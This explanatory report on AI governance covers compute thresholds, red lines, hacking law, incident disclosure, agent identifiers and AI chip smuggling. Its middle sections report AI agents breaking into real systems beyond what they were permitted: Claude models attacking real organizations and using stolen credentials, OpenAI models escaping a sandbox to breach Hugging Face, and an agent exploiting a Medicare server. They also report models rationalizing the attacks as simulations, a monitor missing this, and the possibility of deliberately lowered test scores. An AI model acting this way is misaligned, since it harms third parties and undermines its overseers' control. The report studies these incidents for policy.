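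Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's guide, describes this gap but says developers probably can't rely on it in Europe, where the Commission can consider a model's capabilities directly. To close the gap, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

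### Too many models above the threshold

Growing budgets push more models over a fixed threshold, even though some efficient models stay under it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. It forecasts faster growth each year. These forecasts could be too high if developers use better algorithms to save compute, as Anthropic apparently has, rather than to train larger models.

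The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, has a chapter on systemic risk meant for only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. One company can release many models, so 165 models don't imply 165 companies. The Code also reduces the work for related models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the subject, explains that once a developer has shown that its largest model is safe, it has little more to do for smaller ones with similar safeguards.

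France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. According to the talk on the Code, the Code's chairs had publicly suggested a threshold of 10²⁶.

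The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The threshold was unchanged when the rules became enforceable.

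The EU is under pressure to adopt a threshold of 10²⁶ just as Anthropic is urging Americans to abandon it. Both sides have a point, because a threshold of 10²⁵ covers many unremarkable models and one of 10²⁶ misses some of the best. No single threshold avoids both errors, because models with the same training compute now differ so much in capability.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), saying that governments had never justified either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers can predict fairly well how additional compute improves a model's ability to predict text, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, will appear. Setting a threshold at the point where danger begins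 requires predicting when such skills will appear.

Hooker also showed that small models were improving quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, while the laws count training operations. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7×10²³ FLOP. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The smaller model still performed better with less compute, so Hooker's conclusion still holds, but training compute predicted performance less badly than parameter count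 did.

The biological threshold in Biden's order is a better example for Hooker's argument. One model exceeded it sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, even if the model learned the same dangerous skills.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misread what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". It is loosely related to how well a model predicts text, which is loosely related to what the model can do, which is loosely related to the harm it might cause. They think a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify which models deserve notification and testing, and that most of the safeguards should then be based on the test results. Other regulators also use first filters, such as the US Environmental Protection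 Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full assessment of the ecological risk.

The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. If Egret turns out to be safe, Alder has paid for some tests and paperwork, and it can ask the EU for release from the remaining duties. The reply works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never passes them to the second stage. This may have seemed a minor problem in 2024, when Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defense of thresholds, could say that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure makes that much less safe to assume, and McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

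The evidence so far supports Heim and Koessler's view of what a compute threshold should do, and Hooker's prediction that a fixed threshold would stop doing it.

### Other ways to draw the line

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would combine several measures of risk into an index and examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This would keep pace with the field, but the number of models examined would depend on which ones regulators rank. Five percent of the 120,000 models that Hugging Face hosted in 2023 is 6,000. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether their models would be examined, and regulators would examine the same share of models even in a year when none were dangerous.

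"Effective compute" adjusts the operation count for better algorithms. If training has become 23 times as efficient since 2023, a run of 10²⁵ operations today counts as 2.3×10²⁶. Researchers would first have to agree on how to measure the gain, and developers would have to reveal some of their most valuable methods. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute useful inside companies but advise regulators against using it for now.

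Capability tests measure what legislators care about more directly than compute does. If the concern is biological weapons, an evaluator can ask the model for help with them. But a developer can only run the full tests after training, which is too late to decide how well to protect the weights from theft during the run. Tests can also miss abilities that a model has, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Developers might also choose easy tests or, as with registries, lower a model's scores on purpose. Capability tests are therefore a poor way to decide who must report to the regulator, but they remain the best basis for decisions about models the regulator already knows about.

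Legislators could also regulate developers by their revenue or spending. A company knows both before it trains a model, and a better algorithm doesn't automatically lower either. Duties on the whole company could cover its internal use of AI and the pace of its research, which McCandlish thinks regulators should consider alongside the size of a training run. Revenue is the weaker measure because a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product has none. A spending threshold would cover that laboratory but miss a small team that found a much cheaper method.

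Combining tests can correct these errors, depending on whether the law requires all of them to be met or only one. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions, which spares small companies but leaves more models uncovered. The EU covers a model if it passes the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it, which covers more models but requires officials to notice the ones below 10²⁵.

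A law could do both by setting a 10²⁵ threshold for large developers and granting a power to designate dangerous models from anyone else. This would answer much of Sacks' objection that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden small developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. The threshold would still need revising. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by almost two-thirds during each year of delay.

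## Can the law forbid an AI system particular actions?

Registries and compute thresholds help a regulator decide which systems to examine, while action restrictions forbid something outright, usually regardless of the model's size. Some forbid people to use AI for certain purposes, and others ban certain kinds of AI-generated content. Newer proposals would also ban actions a system takes on its own, such as copying itself to another machine or breaking into a computer. These bans are the hardest to enforce, because a system may break them without being asked to, and months may pass before anyone notices.

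### Bans on uses and on content

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. Employers and schools may not use AI to read the emotions of staff or students, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for a few listed purposes, such as searching for a kidnapping victim. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

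The same program can be legal for one purpose and illegal for another. A film studio may use emotion-reading software to see how a test audience reacts to a trailer, but an employer may not use it to watch staff. Officials therefore learn little by inspecting the program. They have to find out how the employer uses it, and they depend on complaints from people who may not know the software exists.

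China's rules focus more on content. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a labeling rule in force since September 2025. AI-generated material must carry a visible label and a hidden marker in the file, which platforms must check. A rule that followed in July 2026 bars AI companion services from encouraging self-harm, fostering emotional dependency or offering minors a virtual family member.

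Bans on content are easier to check. An official can open a test account and ask for the forbidden material, and the company can filter every answer before the user sees it. The ban on emotional dependency is an exception, because dependency may build up over months of conversation without any single message breaking a rule.

### Red lines for the system itself

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that governments list a few things no AI system may do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Developers would have to show, before releasing a system, that it will not cross these "red lines". Russell told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that systems which break such rules should come off the market.

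This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown is unlikely enough. The list doesn't need to include every serious danger. Russell expects that developers would have to understand and control a system far better than they do now to show that it will never copy itself, which should make it safer in other ways too.

The idea gained wide support in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organizations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but left them to choose the lines. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* lists the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's head of information security among the signatories, and gives self-replication and the impersonation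 of human beings as examples of possible lines.

By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. Even the EU's AI Act doesn't require developers of the largest models to show that a model will never take a particular action.

### What counts as breaking in

Even a rule that sounds as clear as forbidding an AI system to enter a computer without authorization can be hard to interpret. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, has forbidden people to do this since 1986, but courts are still working out what it means for agents.

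Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon objected partly because the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. An appeals court lifted the order in August, holding that Perplexity does not "access" Amazon's computers through its agent, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's statement that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The court left its ruling in place in September, according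 to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization, or whether a developer might control some other agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access. The ruling helps companies whose agents follow customers' instructions. It would be less useful to a developer whose agent breaks into a computer system during the developer's own tests, because no customer is directing the agent.

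"Without authorization" is also hard to apply. The same appeals court had earlier ruled that collecting data a website makes public isn't unauthorized access, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI agent went further on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, and used it to read internal program files and settings. It never needed a password, so there was no login page to show where lawful research became a break-in.

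Authorization also depends on agreements that an agent may not be able to see. Companies hire security testers to break into their systems, and the same commands would be criminal without a contract. Giving every agent a written list of the computers it may attack would only partly solve this problem. An agent that researches medical spending has to visit websites that nobody could list in advance, so its rule would have to distinguish using a site from breaking into it.

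### Testing for something that must never happen

Suppose a law requires Alder to show that Heron won't break into computers. Alder gives Heron 150 tasks designed to elicit break-ins, and Heron doesn't break into a computer in any of them.

If Heron's chance of a break-in on each task is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5 percent is about 3/n. For 150 tasks, that is 2 percent, or 20,000 break-ins in a million similar tasks. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, Alder would need about 3 million tests without a break-in. At ten hours each, they would take 30 million hours of running time.

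Even 3 million clean tests would cover only conditions like those tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows why this matters. Anthropic regularly tests its Claude models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, and Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations.

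In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials taken from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped only after concluding that the company was real.

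These incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 similar runs would have about a 96 percent chance of producing no such incident. But when Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. So no single number describes how likely the model is to break into a computer. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

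Newer models did better on the simulated exercise, though not well enough to comply with a red line. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every run where the models caused severe harm, their written reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model might therefore behave better with real targets than in tests, but it could also behave worse if it is more careful when it recognizes a test.

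During a real break-in, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### What a mathematical guarantee could cover

Some researchers want to replace tests with proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a three-part plan for "guaranteed safe" AI. A "world model" describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification. Unlike tests, the proof would cover every situation the world model describes, including ones nobody thought to try.

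To prove that Heron will never enter a computer without authorization, Alder would need a world model, a mathematical description of the computers Heron might reach and of who has permission to use them. This would be difficult to build. Proponents answer that a small program could stand between Heron and the outside world and pass on only permitted messages. Engineers could then prove things about that simpler program without understanding Heron. Some proponents would also build such checks into chips.

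This is realistic for small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, but proponents expect AI to greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

A proof of this kind might have prevented OpenAI's best-known incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment sealed except for one link to the outside. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how the models found a flaw in the software running that link, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, taking some 17,000 actions in under two days. Software proven to have no such flaw would probably have contained the models. In Anthropic's case the connection was open,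 so a proof would have helped only if it covered how people had set up the environment.

Sealing a system off works only when it doesn't need the internet. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case was doing online research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case where the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. A proof covering agents like these would have to separate permitted uses of the web from break-ins, which leaves most of the original difficulty in place.

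If "show" means "prove", Russell's requirement would currently keep every general-purpose agent with internet access off the market. Russell thinks developers who can't meet the requirement should build their systems differently, and that their difficulty is no reason to drop it. That position is consistent, but a government that adopts it should recognize that the requirement is close to a ban.

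### Who knew, and when

Without a guarantee that an AI system won't take a forbidden action, enforcement depends on catching violations afterwards. In most of the 2026 incidents, the developer held the best evidence and took weeks or months to find it.

| Incident | Break-in | When the developer found it | When the victim learned whose AI it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September |
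| Claude models, three organizations | April at the earliest | July 24 | From July 27 |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, by an email that staff first saw on September 11 |
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | July 11 | Reportedly about a week later | July 21 |

Information Age reconstructed the Medicare timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of past runs and told the government four weeks later. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

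Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach, which may have affected three other government systems, in a speech to the United Nations in late September (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The damage seems to have been small, as Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

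Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

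Anthropic would probably not have found its cases when it did without OpenAI's disclosure. It began its review two days after the disclosure and found three incidents within another day. The evidence had been in its records since the spring, and a law requiring regular searches might have led the company to find it sooner.

Automatic monitoring can also catch violations as they happen. Anthropic found that its newest live monitors reliably catch this behavior, but that another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning and actions afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation made them look permissible. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

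### Tracing an agent to its owner

Hugging Face did not know for five days whose agents had attacked it. Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that the company believed it was dealing with criminals, so it hired forensic specialists and went to the police. It could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which models were behind it.

Agent identifiers are meant to close this gap. In 2024 the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an ID to each running copy of an AI system, so that anyone dealing with it could look up information such as who is responsible for it. Hadfield's proposed registry of agents would give courts a name and address to go with such an ID. Websites could refuse agents without one, which would give honest companies a reason to adopt the scheme. Identifiers would help with Amazon's complaint against Perplexity, since Amazon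 wanted to know when an agent was accessing its site.

China has gone furthest toward a national system. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy document on agents, which Legal 500 describes as the country's first for the sector. It calls for developers to distinguish between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's approval, and decisions the agent may make alone. It also calls for records that let investigators trace an agent's important actions. Seven national technical documents cover how agents identify themselves and describe their abilities to one another. None of these documents sets binding rules specifically for agents yet, although companies may follow them so that their products work together.

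Identifiers would have done little to stop the 2026 break-ins, because an agent that exploits a flaw in a server doesn't have to identify itself. Mythos 5 registered its account with the software repository through a disposable email service, then entered the security company's systems with someone else's credentials. A label that the developer's own network attaches to all outgoing traffic would be harder for an agent to avoid. With such a label, the Australian government might have known in June whose agent was on its server. But the label would fail whenever an agent leaves through an unexpected route, as OpenAI's models did in July.

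### Is ordinary law enough?

A model has no money to lose and prison would not deter it, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Some observers concluded from the Hugging Face case that AI needs no special rule. Cohen and colleagues quote one description of the case as "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", since people had chosen to switch off the safeguards. Chinese courts have taken a similar approach to false statements by AI. One held that an AI system has no legal personality and that its provider is liable if at fault. Another rejected a company's attempt to avoid a defamation claim by arguing that its AI search tool was autonomous.

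This approach avoids many of the problems above because a court can ask whether the company took reasonable precautions, without deciding what a model believed or whether its developer could have proved anything in advance. Internal records of who approved which safeguards would help the court decide.

Hacking laws, however, mostly punish people who meant to break in. Alston & Bird (2026) note that a person who knowingly did what these agents did would be committing a crime, but that the law is less clear when an agent does it. Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use the CFAA's provision on reckless damage. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction. But that provision still requires intentional access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's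 computers and misjudged the damage, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained. A June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI for hacking, but it doesn't remove the need to show intent.

Other countries have the same gap. The law firm Sparke Helmore says intent could be difficult to prove under Australia's Criminal Code when a model acts on its own. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of serious cyber harm should be an offense.

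The newer AI laws don't fill this gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably wouldn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Three of the four kinds of incident the laws cover require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth is one in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The Medicare breach seems even further from that definition than the Hugging Face attack.

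Legislators could fix much of this without writing rules for machines. Common law has long held the keeper of a tiger liable for injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was, and a statute could treat the developer or operator of an agent the same way. That would remove the problem of intent. But developers and operators would still have little incentive to prevent behavior that causes only small damage, as in the Medicare case, even if the same behavior could be disastrous in a more capable system. Strict liability also wouldn't help victims who never find out they were harmed.

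A red line is more useful here if crossing it triggers duties than if a developer must prove in advance that its system won't cross it. If an agent enters a computer without authorization, its operator would have to tell the victim and the regulator within days, whether or not anyone intended the break-in or suffered a loss. Anthropic contacted the three organizations three days after finding the break-ins, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. The law would also have to make companies search their records, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives them a reason not to look.

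## Can governments know where AI chips are?

Most of the evidence about the 2026 break-ins was in the records of the companies whose agents carried them out. AI chips should be easier for officials to track, because they are physical goods that few companies can make. They are also expensive. In one smuggling case, 5,600 H100s were worth about $140 million, or about $25,000 each. At that price, the 30,000 chips that Alder rented to train Heron would cost $750 million to buy. Anyone training a similar model in secret would have to hide a purchase or rental on that scale.

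Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, in order to limit what China can build. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rule. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, but American companies design them and the factories use American technology, and the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods on those grounds. BIS also requires the factories to screen chips. If BIS hasn't approved a chip's designer, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless it can show otherwise. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a rule issued in November 2026 narrowed the ways to show this.

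The list of restricted chips keeps changing. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The government reversed that decision in July 2025 and later allowed some sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without weakening China's drive to make its own chips.

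Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers learn to manage with fewer chips and a gray market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. The first problem weakens both compute thresholds and export controls. How much the gray market matters depends on how many chips get past the controls.

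### Counting smuggled chips

Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the company that will use its chips. The chips may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and smugglers can divert them at each step, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Typically, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By the time anyone investigates, the shell company may have disappeared. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies university purchases as a smuggling route. Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them fairly openly, because Chinese law doesn't forbid it.

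Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the scale of smuggling. It estimates that the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 had as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, which would be about a third of China's AI compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

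Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first collected a dozen alleged smuggling cases from indictments and news investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

The second calculation started from the Chinese market. Following earlier work, Epoch assumed that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied the number of dealers by their sales and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave a median of about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two calculations, giving more weight to the first.

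The two results are close, but their 90 percent intervals run from 180,000 to 1.6 million and from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Intervals that wide could easily have overlapped even if one result was badly wrong.

Most of the uncertainty in the first calculation comes from the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect:

T = K / d

T is the total smuggled, K is the detected amount that really reached China, and d is the share detected. Epoch's median for d is 25 percent. Together with its median total of 530,000, this implies that K is roughly 130,000. Holding K fixed and changing only d gives very different totals:

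| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 million | about 52 percent |
| 25 percent | 530,000 | about 31 percent |
| 50 percent | 265,000 | about 18 percent |
| 80 percent | 165,000 | about 12 percent |

The last column assumes that China had another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, which is roughly what Epoch's figures imply. Smuggling could therefore be a minor source of China's AI compute or the main one, depending on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch based its 25 percent estimate of that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

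The estimate also relies heavily on two cases, which make up almost 90 percent of the detected total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025, though it alleges that most of the servers went there. Epoch assumed that at least half did.

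The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China or elsewhere, so Epoch's range for this case starts at zero.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. This is broadly similar to Epoch's figure of 169,000 for the same year, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because Epoch borrowed much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS.

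Despite the smuggling, the controls have probably helped keep China's share of the world's AI compute small, although China itself has also restricted imports of the H20. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time. If that is also a third of China's compute, China had only about 9 percent of the world total, including smuggled chips. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

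But a country can be short of chips while one of its companies has plenty. The median estimate is 22 times the size of the cluster that trained Heron. Losing 3 percent of the world's chips may be tolerable if a rule is meant to keep a whole economy behind, but losing a fraction of that would be enough to defeat a rule meant to stop anyone in China from training a dangerous model.

### Why officials lose track

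BIS looks for diverted chips by checking trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' voluntary disclosures, and by visiting buyers abroad. It has few people to make these visits. In 2025, CNAS researchers pointed out that a single export control officer covered Australia and all of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia and Singapore. A visit also confirms only where the chips are that day, since the owner can move them afterward.

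American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). They do this only with shipments already under investigation, so it helps build a case against known suspects but doesn't reveal new ones.

Feldgoise thinks that stopping smuggling completely would be impossible and that BIS should aim to find and break up the large rings. Epoch's list of cases supports this focus, since two operations account for most of the chips on it. But large operations are easier to detect, so the list may understate how many chips small dealers move.

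### Locating a chip by signal delay

Instead of sending someone to look at a chip, BIS could have the chip answer a signal. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

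distance ≤ 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a company in Kuala Lumpur. If a server in the city sends the chip a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

In practice cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,000 kilometers. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nobody can make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen can't look closer than it is. The server therefore has to be near where the chip is supposed to be. GPS signals, by contrast, are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake.

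A network of such servers would be cheap. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total. A software update for the chips might cost less than $1 million. The Supermicro case alone involves $2.5 billion in servers, so the system would pay for itself if it prevented a small part of one such scheme.

The method's main weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key and put it in another machine. That machine could then answer from Malaysia while the real chip runs in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

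A missing reply is also hard to interpret. The owner may have smuggled the chip, unplugged it for repairs or installed it in a secure data center with no internet connection. If BIS checked a million exported chips and 1 percent failed to respond for innocent reasons, it would have 10,000 false leads to sort through. A central registry of who is supposed to have each chip would help, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of location checks, recommends combining the two.

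### CSET's comparison of methods

In 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET published the most complete comparison of ways to locate chips. They considered five kinds of method: inspectors visit the chips, owners mail chips in for inspection, owners show them on video, companies track them with inventory software, and a system estimates their position from GPS, network connections or signal delay.

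They judged each method by four criteria: whether someone outside the company can check the result, whether the location is accurate enough, whether the method resists cheating, and whether regulators can repeat it. Only physical inspection and signal delay met all four. The others weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare each method's cost with the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspection never found more chips per dollar than signal delay. That is a strong result for signal delay, though the simulations can't show how smugglers would respond to a real system. Feldgoise says that the checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much.

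CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but often not to tell apart two nearby data centers. A capable adversary might also fake a chip's location.

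Location checks would also do little about chips that smugglers have already moved. Their owners have no reason to install an update that reports where the chips are, and BIS can't make them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, or a periodic inspection or inventory at the buyer's site.

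On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the bill to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text of the defense bill, released on December 8, includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so chip tracking has a better chance of passing than it had as a separate bill.

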